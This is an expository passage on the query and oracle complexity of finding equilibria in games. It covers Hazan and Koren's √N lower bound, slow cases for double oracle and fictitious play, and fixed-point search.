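An algorithm can solve the hidden-row game of the last section with a single best-response call, because row r is the best response to every column. But a best-response oracle does not always reduce the running time from a power of N to a power of n. Hazan and Koren proved that approximating the value of an N × N zero-sum game takes time of order √N in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, even when the algorithm has best-response oracles for both players as well as payoff queries.

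The oracle halves the exponent, reducing the number of steps from order N = 2^n to order 2^(n/2). At a billion steps a second, 2^(n/2) steps take 13 days when strategies have 100-bit names, compared with trillions of years for the search for the hidden row. With 200-bit names, 2^(n/2) steps take 40 trillion years.

### A hill with one peak and a very long path

The lower bound starts from a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. The n-dimensional hypercube has one corner for every n-bit string, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in a single bit. A function f gives each corner a whole-number height. Only one corner, the peak, is a local maximum, so every other corner has a higher neighbour. An algorithm can query the height of any corner and must determine whether the peak's height is even or odd.

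Every local maximum is the global maximum, so repeatedly moving to a higher neighbour always reaches it, but this can take exponentially many steps. Aldous used random walks to construct functions whose maximum is hard to find. In *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments*, Aaronson used a more regular kind of random path to show that every randomised algorithm needs on the order of 2^(n/2)/n² evaluations.

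The path starts at a known corner and cycles through the n bits in order, with a coin toss deciding whether to flip each one. It stops after 2^(n/2)/100 steps, and its last corner is the peak. The height of a corner on the path is the number of the last step at which the path visits it. All other corners are lower than the path, and their heights decrease with distance from the starting corner. A climb from any corner therefore leads onto the path and along it to the peak. We then double all the heights and toss one more coin to decide whether to add 1 at the peak. Every other corner has an even height, so only evaluating the peak itself can determine the parity of its height.

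Any n consecutive steps re-randomise every bit, so the path's position after them is uniformly random, whatever it was before. Finding the path at one step therefore gives an algorithm no information about where the path will be n steps later. The algorithm can follow the path one step at a time, which takes order 2^(n/2) evaluations. It can also try random corners to find a later point on the path, but the path contains at most one corner in 100 · 2^(n/2). For n = 40, that is about 10,000 corners out of a trillion.

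Aaronson's proof compares pairs of paths that are identical up to a random step and then diverge. The two height functions differ only on the parts after the split. For nearly every path, a newly drawn final part passes through any given corner with probability at most of order n²/2^(n/2). One evaluation can therefore distinguish only that fraction of the pairs, but an algorithm that is usually correct must distinguish most of them.

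This bound is close to the best possible. Aldous pointed out that an algorithm can evaluate about √n · 2^(n/2) random corners, then climb from the highest. Only about 2^(n/2)/√n corners are likely to be higher than that starting point, and each step of the climb evaluates n neighbours. Randomness is essential to this method. For functions that may have several local maxima, Aaronson cites a lower bound of order 2^n/√n on the evaluations a deterministic algorithm needs to find one.

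### Turning the hill into a game

Hazan and Koren give each player one strategy for every corner of the cube. The entry G(i, j) is what the row player pays the column player, so in the earlier notation B = G and A = 1 − G. Write k for the peak. The entries are

- G(k, k) = 1/4 if the height of the peak is even, and 3/4 if it is odd;
- for all other pairs, G(i, j) = 0 if f(i) ≥ f(j), and 1 otherwise.

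Away from the entry (k, k), the player on the higher corner wins, and the row player wins ties.

Suppose both players choose k. If the row player switches to any other corner, she loses 1 because the column player is now higher. If the column player switches, he receives 0. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium and the value of the game is G(k, k).

For n = 2, let f(00) = 1, f(01) = f(10) = 2 and f(11) = 3. The matrix is

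| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **01** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **11** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The row player loses at most 3/4 by playing the last row, and the column player gains at least 3/4 by playing the last column, so the value is 3/4. If f(11) were 4 instead of 3, only one of the sixteen entries would change, and the value would be 1/4. An algorithm that estimates the value with an error below 1/4 therefore determines the parity of f(11).

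Finding an approximate equilibrium is no easier than finding the value. Suppose an algorithm outputs two mixed strategies that both give the peak k probability 0. The column player could then get 1 by switching to k, and the row player could reduce her payment to 0 by doing the same. These gains add up to 1, so one of the players can gain at least 1/2. In an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε below 1/2, at least one player must therefore use k with positive probability, and evaluating f at the strategies in the output gives the parity.

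### A best response is a step uphill

This argument requires that a best-response call not reveal the peak from far away. Hazan and Koren show that it need not. The oracle can return the highest corner among those the opponent plays with positive probability and their neighbours.

If the peak is not in S, the highest corner in S has a higher neighbour, so the oracle's answer j is higher than every corner in S. A column player who chooses j receives the maximum payoff of 1 against every strategy in S, and a row player who chooses j has the minimum loss of 0.

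If the peak k is in S, the oracle returns k, which is a best response for either player. Column k earns 1 against every row except k, and against row k it earns 1/4 or 3/4 while all other columns earn 0. Row k loses 0 against every column except k, and against column k it loses 1/4 or 3/4 while all other rows lose 1.

In the example, calling the oracle on 00 returns 01 or 10, and calling it on 01 returns 11. A payoff query for 11 against 11 then gives 3/4. The climb works the same way on a larger cube, but the path may have 2^(n/2)/100 steps.

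The peak is also a best response to every mixed strategy in these games, so an oracle that broke ties in its favour would end the search on the first call. Hazan and Koren's definition lets the oracle break ties in any way, and their proof depends on this. A practical best-response program might well break ties less harmfully, so the bound applies to algorithms that must work with every valid oracle.

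### What the proof counts

Let M be the number of different strategies the algorithm names, either in payoff queries or in the lists it gives to a best-response oracle. The values of f at these corners and their neighbours, at most M(n + 1) corners in total, determine all the oracles' answers. By Aaronson's bound, M(n + 1) must be at least of order 2^(n/2)/n², so M is at least of order √N/(log N)³. Writing down each strategy takes at least one step, so the running time is at least M.

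This does not by itself bound the number of calls. Suppose the algorithm makes r payoff queries and q best-response calls, each with a list of at most s strategies. It names at most qs + 2r strategies, which gives

qs + 2r ≥ c · √N/(log₂ N)³

for some constant c > 0. Take n = 200 and lists of up to 10,000 strategies. The right-hand side is about c · 10^23, so if the algorithm makes few payoff queries, it needs about c · 10^19 calls. More generally, if the length of the lists is polynomial in n, the total number of queries is exponential in n.

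Longer lists reduce the number of calls needed. On these games, an algorithm can first make √(N/s) calls, each on a list of s random corners. The highest corner in all these lists is likely to have about √(N/s) corners above it, and each further call moves up at least one place. Order √(N/s) calls are therefore enough, but the counting argument gives a lower bound of only order (√N)/s, up to logarithmic factors. With s = N, one call on the uniform distribution returns the peak.

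The counting argument does not cover an oracle that accepts a mixed strategy as a sampling procedure instead of a list, but this does not imply that a few calls to such an oracle would solve every zero-sum game. To prove a lower bound for this stronger oracle, one would need games in which even the best response to a mixed strategy spread over many pure strategies provides little information.

It is also less clear that such a call should count as one unit of time. A route planner that receives a list of traffic patterns can average the travel times and find the shortest path. If it receives a program that generates traffic patterns, it may have to estimate the averages from samples, in which case its path will be only approximately the shortest.

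### Counting calls in a related problem

Lower bounds on the number of oracle calls are possible even when the length of the input is not counted. *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026) shows this for a learner who knows a set of T items but not their ranking, and who must predict, one item at a time, whether each lies below a hidden threshold. The learner can give an oracle any list of items with labels, and the oracle returns a labelling of all T items that agrees with the list and with the true ranking. Each call counts as one, however long the list.

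Suppose the oracle always returns the labelling that puts as few items as possible below the threshold. Li proves that every deterministic learner then makes at least T − 1 mistakes and calls in total for some ranking and threshold. An item's name takes only about log₂ T bits, so this bound is again exponential in the length of a name. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) had already shown, in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, that a randomised learner needs only order log T calls and makes order log T mistakes. The learner picks two random items from those still in doubt, labels one "below" and the other "above", and predicts according to the oracle's answer. With constant probability the answer puts at least a third of the doubtful items on each side, so a mistake rules out a constant fraction of them.

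How the oracle chooses among valid answers matters as much as randomness. If it always returns the middle valid threshold, a deterministic learner makes at most ⌈log₂ T⌉ calls and at most ⌈log₂ T⌉ mistakes. For T = 1,024, that is at most 10 of each, whereas the less helpful oracle forces a combined total of at least 1,023. Li's result does not transfer to zero-sum games, but it suggests that a bound for best-response oracles should specify how they break ties and how their inputs count toward the complexity.

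### An algorithm that matches the bound

On the hill, sampling √N corners and climbing from the highest takes about √N steps. Hazan and Koren's method for arbitrary zero-sum games works similarly, although a general game has no heights to compare.

The algorithm simulates repeated play. After each round, it queries the oracle for each player's best response to everything the opponent has played so far, and this response is the player's current leader. A player's strategies can be ranked by the last round in which each of them leads, with the final leader first. If the game lasts T rounds, a random sample of about 2√N · ln T strategies contains one of the top √N in this ranking with probability at least 1 − 1/√T.

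Let z be such a strategy, and let T₀ be the last round in which z leads. No strategy has a better record than z at that point, so up to round T₀ the player only has to do about as well as the best strategy in the sample. After T₀, only strategies that rank above z can lead. There are fewer than √N of these, so the player can keep a list of recent leaders and compete with those. The player doesn't know T₀ during play, so the algorithm runs one learning rule for the sample and another for the recent leaders, and a third rule shifts weight between the two according to their results.

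Updating the weights of √N strategies in every round would cost too much. Instead, the rule for the sample updates one randomly chosen strategy per round and magnifies the change to compensate. This makes each round cheap, but the weights become noisier and the player needs more rounds. The rule for recent leaders uses the same trick, with lists of length 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about √N, because the useful length isn't known in advance. The player's average regret after T rounds is at most

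40 · N^(1/4) · ln(NT)/√T.

The average regret falls below ε after about √N/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and the players' average strategies then form an approximate equilibrium. One player can skip the algorithm and play a best response to the other's past play, as in fictitious play.

The bound on running time depends on a favourable way of counting steps. The list of past plays grows by one entry per round, and Hazan and Koren let the algorithm extend this list instead of resending it in full. If every call had to include a fresh copy, T rounds would take order T² steps, which is order N for constant ε. The constants are also large. For N = 2^40, ε = 0.1 and a 99% chance of success, the theorem requires about 10^16 rounds, nearly ten thousand times N. For N = 2^100, it requires about 4 × 10^25 rounds, well below N ≈ 10^30.

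The double oracle algorithm repeatedly solves a small game, then enlarges it with best responses to the solution. It can take exponentially many iterations even if each player has an equilibrium strategy that uses only two pure strategies, according to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024).

### Why log N examples are enough in statistical learning

The same kind of oracle is far more powerful when the data come from a fixed source. Suppose a learner wants to choose among N hypotheses, and that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality,

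2 ln(2N/δ)/ε²

examples are enough to estimate every hypothesis's average loss to within ε/2, with probability at least 1 − δ. One call to the oracle, which learning theorists call an empirical risk minimiser or ERM, then returns a hypothesis within ε of the best. For N = 2^100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 15,000 examples. Against an opponent, √N is about 10^15.

Hazan and Koren's second construction divides the N strategies into √N blocks of √N each and hides one good strategy at a random place in every block. In round t, the opponent's move gives loss 0 to the good strategies in block t and later blocks, and loss 1 to all other strategies. The good strategy in the last block therefore has loss 0 in every round. But after t rounds, the good strategy in block t has also had no losses, so the oracle can return that one, which then has loss 1 in every later round. A good record on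 past examples predicts good results on new ones when the source is fixed, but here the opponent's next move defeats the strategy that the oracle has just returned.

To avoid a loss in a given round, the player must find the good strategy in that round's block before or during the round. The oracle can't help, because it can always answer with a strategy whose number already appears in its input. Searching a small fraction of a block finds its good strategy with probability at most twice that fraction. The player therefore needs to examine at least √N/4 strategies on average to get an expected average regret below 1/2, a bound not weakened by a logarithmic factor.

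The number of hypotheses N is a crude measure of how hard a class is to learn. The Littlestone dimension d is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on an ideal learner who knows the whole class, when some hypothesis in it is always right. It is at most log₂ N and can be finite when N is infinite. Attias and colleagues proved that, on some classes, a learner that can access the class only through an ERM oracle makes on the order of 2^d mistakes with any finite number of calls. In their construction, the opponent picks each new question at random from a continuum, so the learner has no chance of having included it in an earlier oracle call, even if the inputs to those calls were long.

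An exponential dependence on d is also sufficient. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias et al., 2023) gives a learner that makes at most C^d mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, for a constant C. For zero-sum games with payoffs of 0 and 1, the paper's version of the double oracle algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in about C^(d/ε²) iterations, where d is now the Littlestone dimension of the game. This covers games with infinitely many strategies if d is small. In a finite game, d can be as large as log₂ N, which makes the bound a power of N, as Hazan and Koren's result suggests.

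### Continuous choices

Hazan and Koren also apply their bound to a player who chooses a point in the n-dimensional unit cube each round. The loss functions are 1-Lipschitz, so a move of length r changes the loss by at most r. If the losses are also convex, there are efficient methods whose regret does not depend on n. Hazan and Koren state that without convexity, an average regret below 1/2 takes time of order 2^(n/2), up to a polynomial factor in n, even with an oracle that minimises any weighted sum of the losses.

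The proof treats the corners of the cube as N = 2^n separate strategies and extends the losses to the interior by averaging. The loss at a point x is 1/√n times the expected loss at a random corner whose i-th bit is 1 with probability x(i). The factor 1/√n makes the function 1-Lipschitz, but it also keeps every loss at or below 1/√n, so the argument can apply only to regret below about 1/(2√n). Payoff queries are also a problem, because a query at an interior point returns an exact average over as many as 2^n corners, which an algorithm could use to find a good corner by repeatedly halving the cube.

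A different extension avoids both difficulties. Let the loss be 1 everywhere except within distance 1/2 of a corner. At distance r < 1/2 from a corner with original loss f, let it be

1 − (1 − f)(1/2 − r).

Corners are at least 1 apart, so these dips do not overlap, and the function is 1-Lipschitz. The answer to a payoff query now depends on a single corner, and moving from a point to its nearest corner never increases the loss. The loss at a corner is (1 + f)/2, so differences between corners are half as large as before. Achieving average regret below 1/4 in the cube would therefore mean achieving average regret below 1/2 in the original problem, which takes time of order √N = 2^(n/2).

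### Best responses without payoffs

In all these results, the algorithm can use both best-response and payoff queries. *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2018) studies what algorithms can do with best-response queries alone, in two-player games that need not be zero-sum. The goal is to find a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium, in which every pure strategy that a player uses has an expected payoff within ε of a best response's.

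Suppose the row player has m strategies and the column player has N. If a column is a best response to two of the row player's mixed strategies, it is also a best response to every mixture of the two. The best responses therefore divide the row player's mixed strategies into at most N convex regions, and each query shows which region a point belongs to. Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío query points until every mixed strategy lies close to one whose region they know, and use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that this is enough to find an equilibrium. For constant m, the number of queries is polynomial in N and log(1/ε), and the same holds with the players' roles reversed. This bound is still exponential in n when N is exponential in n.

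If the row player has only two strategies, a more direct search removes the dependence on N. Let x be the probability of row 1. For a given x, the search queries the column player's best response to x, then the row player's best response to that column. If the row player's response is row 1 at x = 1, or row 2 at x = 0, the search has found a pure equilibrium. Otherwise the response is row 1 at x = 0 and row 2 at x = 1, and halving this interval k times gives two values of x, 2^(−k) apart, at which the responses differ. Let a and b be the column player's best responses at these two values. At either value, both a and b give the column player a payoff within 2 · 2^(−k) of the best possible. A second search over mixtures of a and b finds one against which the row player's two payoffs differ by at most 2 · 2^(−k).

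This takes at most 3k + 4 calls, each listing at most two strategies. For ε = 0.001, the limit is 37 calls, whether the column player has ten strategies or 2^100. The √N bound does not apply here because both players have N strategies in Hazan and Koren's games.

Best-response queries alone usually cannot determine an exact equilibrium. In a game like matching pennies with unequal stakes, the row player has to mix in exactly the proportion that leaves the column player indifferent. Each query shows only whether the queried mix is above or below this proportion, so any finite number of queries usually leaves an interval of possible values. With two strategies per player, four payoff queries would be enough to compute the proportion exactly. Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío also note that checking a proposed approximate equilibrium with best responses alone is not straightforward, because the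 oracle gives the best strategy but not how much better it is than the others.

With more than two players, the connection with convex regions no longer holds. Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío give an algorithm that uses a finite number of queries, of order p · (pm/ε)^(pm) for p players with m strategies each. For three players with two strategies each and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^11.

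## How double oracle and fictitious play can take exponentially many steps

Programs for large games usually follow a fixed procedure for calling a best-response oracle, and the two classic procedures are double oracle and fictitious play. Hazan and Koren's √N bound for all algorithms applies to both, because each adds at most one new strategy per player per round. On some N × N game, an oracle that breaks ties unhelpfully therefore makes each procedure run for order √N rounds, up to logarithmic factors. But that game is built from a random path that takes exponentially many bits to describe. The results below concern games with much simpler rules, and some hold regardless of how the oracle breaks ties.

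### Double oracle

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced double oracle in 2003. It starts with one strategy for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Compute an equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only the strategies found so far.
2. Call the oracle for each player's best response, among all N strategies, to the opponent's part of that equilibrium.
3. If neither response gains more than ε, output the equilibrium. Otherwise add the responses to the small game.

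Every round except the last adds at least one strategy, so double oracle stops within 2N − 1 rounds. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, look for games with short rules on which it takes nearly that many rounds.

Their first example is matching pennies with k-bit strings. One player writes down k bits, and the other wins by guessing all of them. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly among all 2^k strings, so double oracle has to add every string and takes 2^Θ(k) rounds. It reaches an approximate equilibrium much sooner. After about 2t rounds, both players have the same t strings and mix uniformly over them. The guesser is right with probability 1/t, so the writer could gain 1/t by switching to a string outside these t, while the guesser couldn't gain by switching. For ε = 0.01 this takes about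 200 rounds, whether the strings have 10 bits or 100.

### The bigger-number game

Double oracle is slow on matching pennies only because the equilibrium uses so many strategies. In the bigger-number game, each player uses a single strategy in equilibrium, yet double oracle is slow even for constant ε. Each player names a number from 0 to N − 1. The player with the bigger number wins one point from the other, or two points if the numbers differ by exactly one. Equal numbers score nothing. In the only equilibrium, both players name N − 1.

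With eight numbers, and both players starting from 0, double oracle runs as follows.

| Round | Numbers found so far | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | both play 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | both play 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | both play 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | both play 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | both play 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | both play 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 to 6 | both play 6 | 7 |
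| 8 | 0 to 7 | both play 7 | 7 |

The two-point bonus keeps the steps small. If m is the largest number that the opponent plays with positive probability, m + 1 wins against everything the opponent plays and earns the bonus against m. Any number above m + 1 also wins every time but never earns the bonus. The largest number found so far therefore rises by at most one per round, whichever equilibrium and best response the algorithm picks.

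Random starting numbers hardly help. With probability 1/4 both lie in the lower half, and then the climb takes at least N/2 rounds, so the expected number of rounds is at least N/8. For N = 2^40 that is more than 10^11. Stopping early doesn't help either. As long as the largest number found is some M below N − 1, each player could earn at least one point by switching to M + 1. Since the players' current scores add up to zero, one of them scores at most zero and would gain at least one point by switching, or 1/4 if payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

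With N = 2^k, the players reveal their numbers one binary digit at a time, most significant digit first, without seeing each other's digits. A referee only has to remember whether the difference between the numbers so far is 0, 1 or more than 1, and which player's is larger. There are five possibilities after each pair of digits, so order k states describe the whole game.

### What a bound on one algorithm leaves open

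This bound shows that double oracle is slow on the bigger-number game, not that the game itself is hard. For N = 2^40, sampling √N random numbers and climbing from the largest, as on Hazan and Koren's hill, solves the game in around two million steps, and someone who reads the rules can solve it without taking any.

A lower bound on all algorithms, such as Hazan and Koren's, rules out any such shortcut on its hard games, even though √N is smaller than N/8.

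Many variants of double oracle are called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, and differ mainly in how they mix the strategies found so far. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, consider every rule that computes the mixture from the payoffs of the small game alone. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any N, they construct an N × N zero-sum game on which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy, which takes at least N − 1 rounds. Again, the games need not be hard. For any odd S up to N, the construction can include an equilibrium with S strategies that a different mixing rule finds within S + 2 rounds. That rule uses payoffs from outside the small game, though, so it isn't practical for large games.

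### How much depends on ties

In the bigger-number game, the players can't see each other's digits during play. Zhang and Sandholm also study games with simpler structure, but there the exponential bounds require ties to be broken unfavorably.

If we remove the bonus and the bigger number always wins one point, the game can stop at the first pair of digits that differ. The game is then fully observable, because the players know everything that has happened so far. But every number above the opponent's is a best response. Double oracle still takes order 2^k rounds from random starting numbers if the oracle always returns the smallest of these responses, but the search ends at once if it returns the largest.

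For games in tree form, where the description length is the size of the game tree, both known examples need adversarial starting strategies and an adversarial choice among the equilibria of the small game. The zero-sum example also needs adversarial best responses, which the non-zero-sum example does not. Both bounds apply only when ε is below order 1/k.

In the zero-sum tree, chance picks one of k situations and each player then answers 0 or 1. One situation is matching pennies, and in each of the others the first player always wins by answering 1. Suppose the first player starts by answering 1 in every situation. The second player can then win only at matching pennies, by answering 0, and the other k − 1 answers don't affect the outcome. So the second player has 2^(k−1) best responses, and an oracle that breaks ties adversarially can return a different one in every round.

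The argument for this tree depends on adding replies that do not improve on the previous one. It fails if the algorithm accepts a new strategy only when that strategy gains at least some fixed α > 0, though the argument for the other games still works. It is open whether this change guarantees a polynomial number of rounds on zero-sum trees, and whether an exponential bound for trees can be proved without any of the adversarial choices.

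A small experiment suggests that double oracle may be slow even without bad luck. In a game from *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the first player picks one of two games of rock-paper-scissors, and both players then play it. The second player has nine plans, each giving a move for each game. From random starts, double oracle added all nine in 122 of 150 runs. With m games there would be 3^m plans, but results for two games are little evidence of how the number of rounds grows. For a related family with k games of n moves each, *XDO* proves only that double oracle needs at least k(n − 1) + 1 rounds.

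### Practical results and better variants

Double oracle usually does far better than its worst case. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the original version cut the time to solve a search game, in which an evader tries to slip past sensors, from several hours to tens of seconds. Zhang and Sandholm cite variants that train best responses by reinforcement learning and need only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play in games too large to enumerate, such as Barrage Stratego and StarCraft. Strong play doesn't guarantee a small ε, and checking ε would require an exact best response.

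How fast these algorithms finish depends partly on whether best responses to poor strategies lead toward good ones quickly or one step at a time. The usual explanation for their speed, that many games have equilibria that use few strategies, can't be the whole explanation, because the bigger-number game has an equilibrium with one strategy per player and they can still take exponentially many steps to find it.

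For extensive-form games, better variants add parts of plans instead of whole plans. Bošanský and colleagues add sequences of moves. McAleer and colleagues' extensive-form double oracle (XDO) adds individual moves at each information state, which is a situation the player can tell apart from all others. Its small game allows any combination of the moves found so far. Every round before the last adds at least one move, so the number of rounds is at most the number of information states.

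Suppose chance picks one of 20 games for two players. In each game, both players choose from three moves, and one player wins if the moves match. The general upper bound for plain double oracle is 2 · 3^20 rounds, about seven billion, whereas XDO stops within six. In Leduc poker, a small test game, XDO was closer to equilibrium after seven rounds than plain double oracle was after 150.

Double oracle methods can take exponentially many steps even when they need few rounds. In *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) analyse a version of XDO that halves the permitted error each time it enlarges the small game. The learning rule that solves the small games needs about four times as many steps to halve its error, so 20 enlargements multiply the number of steps by 4^20, or about a trillion. The total work can therefore be exponential in the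 number of information states. Tang and colleagues avoid this by checking for new best responses at regular intervals, which keeps the total polynomial.

Other variants run multiplicative weights on the growing set of strategies instead of solving each small game exactly. Online double oracle resets all weights to be equal whenever it adds a strategy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. Computing this weight takes a single payoff evaluation, because a strategy's total payoff over τ rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets weight 3, the player uses the three with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

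After T rounds, the error of the online version is of order √(k ln k/T), where k is the number of strategies found. The virtual version removes the logarithm, provided new strategies aren't played too much when they are first added. However, its guarantee covers only deviations to strategies already found. Neither bound limits k, which can grow to N.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed around 1950, each player plays a best response in every round to the average of the opponent's past play. Unlike double oracle, it doesn't require solving a smaller game along the way. The proposed equilibrium is each player's average play.

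When both players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock and breaking ties in favour of rock, then paper, they both play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on through the odd numbers. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for this run. After 36 rounds, each player has chosen rock 8 times, paper 12 times and scissors 16 times. Rock earns 20/36, or about 0.556, against that mixture, so each player could gain 0.056. After 144 rounds, the possible gain is half as large. It is proportional to t^(−1/2) after t rounds.

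Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the error of fictitious play goes to zero in every zero-sum game. The players' average strategies approach the set of equilibria but may not converge to a single equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs games in which they never do, whichever best responses the players choose.

Robinson's proof implies an error of order t^(−1/(2N−2)) when both players have N strategies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate is t^(−1/2) for every game, as in rock-paper-scissors. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds at Karlin's rate, but 10^18 times as many at Robinson's rate when N = 10.

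In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) disproved the version of the conjecture that lets players break ties in any way. In their game, each player picks one of N strategies, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if they match and nothing otherwise. Ties are frequent, and an adversary who resolves them can slow the error's decay to t^(−1/N). In the recursive construction, one strategy drops out for a while, the players follow a slow run on the remaining N − 1, and the error from that run adds to the total. The adversary has to keep adapting its choices to the history of play. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2021) showed that the same game converges at the rate Karlin conjectured if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference.

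That left open the case of fixed tie-breaking, which Wang settled with a 10 × 10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the error after t rounds is of order t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In phase k, the players stay in one copy for order k² rounds before moving on. The links cancel much of the progress made in the other copies, so the total advantage of the best reply grows by order k in phase k. After k phases, the players have played order k³ rounds and the advantage is of order k², so the error is of order k²/k³ = 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

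Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extend the idea to rates of t^(−1/k) for every k, using games with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player. After a prescribed first move, every best response is unique. With 76 strategies the rate is t^(−1/8), so reducing the error tenfold takes 10^8 times as many rounds. They developed the games with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. With N strategies per player, the exponent is about 1/√N. It is still open whether the exponent can fall to order 1/N without ties, as it does when an adversary breaks them.

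All these rates describe one fixed game over a long time and hide constants that depend on the game, so they don't determine how many rounds fictitious play needs to reach ε = 0.1 when N = 2^100. Even Karlin's rate would have allowed exponentially many rounds. On Hazan and Koren's games, the error stays above a constant for order √N rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so an error of C/√t would need a C of order at least N^(1/4), which is exponential in n.

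### Following a spiral

When the players share a goal, there are explicit bounds on the number of rounds. In a potential game, a single function records how much any player gains by switching, and the simplest case is a game where both players always receive the same payoff. Fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in all potential games. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, show how long this can take with a family of spiral-shaped payoff matrices. For N = 6 the matrix is

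| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start in the bottom left corner, and fictitious play takes them through the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on to 11, the only pure equilibrium. At a payoff of v, one player could earn v + 1 by switching. But that player judges strategies by their totals over all past rounds, and the current strategy has a large lead, which the better one reduces by only one point per round. Meanwhile, the other player's current strategy earns v points per round and builds an even larger lead, which delays the next switch. Each stage therefore lasts roughly v times as long as the one before.

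In total, fictitious play takes at least on the order of 4^N · ((N/2 − 2)!)^4 rounds when ε is small. For N = 20, this formula gives about 3 × 10^30. The bound holds for every way of breaking ties, and a random starting point lowers the expected number of rounds by at most a factor of order N². Other algorithms need far fewer rounds on this game. If the players take turns best-responding only to each other's latest move, they reach 11 in ten moves. Double oracle takes at most 2N − 1 rounds, or 39 for N = 20, because it never has to find the same strategy twice. Fictitious play has no such limit, and its number of rounds here grows faster than exponentially in N.

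Smoother learning rules can be slow on such games too. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) adapt the spiral to a broad family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. On their two-player games, these rules take 2^Ω(N log N) rounds before the players' current strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, for an ε that shrinks only polynomially in N. They also construct potential games with n players and two strategies each in which fictitious play takes 2^Ω(2^n) rounds to reach ε = 2^(−n), however it breaks ties, even though the complete payoff table has only n · 2^n entries.

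## Nash equilibria and hidden fixed points

In zero-sum games, low regret leads to an approximate equilibrium, and for constant ε a randomised algorithm can find one with order N log N payoff queries. In general two-player games, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the players' average strategies, played independently, may be far from a Nash equilibrium. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium also takes more queries. According to Babichenko's survey, Göös and Rubinstein proved in 2018 that for a small constant ε no power of N below N² is enough, even for randomised algorithms, so an algorithm has to read almost the whole payoff table.

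John Nash's existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem. The lower-bound proofs use the same connection in reverse, turning a continuous map whose fixed point is hard to find into a game whose equilibria reveal that point.

### Fixed points of a map on a cube

Let f be a continuous map from the d-dimensional cube [0,1]^d to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one point x with f(x) = x. An algorithm can query f(x) at any point x, and it has to find an ε-fixed point, where f moves no coordinate by more than ε. If f could change arbitrarily fast, the fixed point could lie in a tiny gap between the points the algorithm has tried, so we usually assume that f is λ-Lipschitz, meaning that changing each coordinate of x by at most r changes each coordinate of f(x) by at most λr.

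Finding a fixed point is easy in one dimension. Take f(x) = 1 − x², whose fixed point is about 0.618. Since f(0.5) = 0.75 is above 0.5 and f(0.75) = 0.4375 is below 0.75, a fixed point lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further evaluation halves the interval, so twenty evaluations locate the point to within a millionth. Applying f repeatedly does not work here. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.75, 0.44, 0.81, 0.35 and so on, approaching a cycle between 0 and 1.

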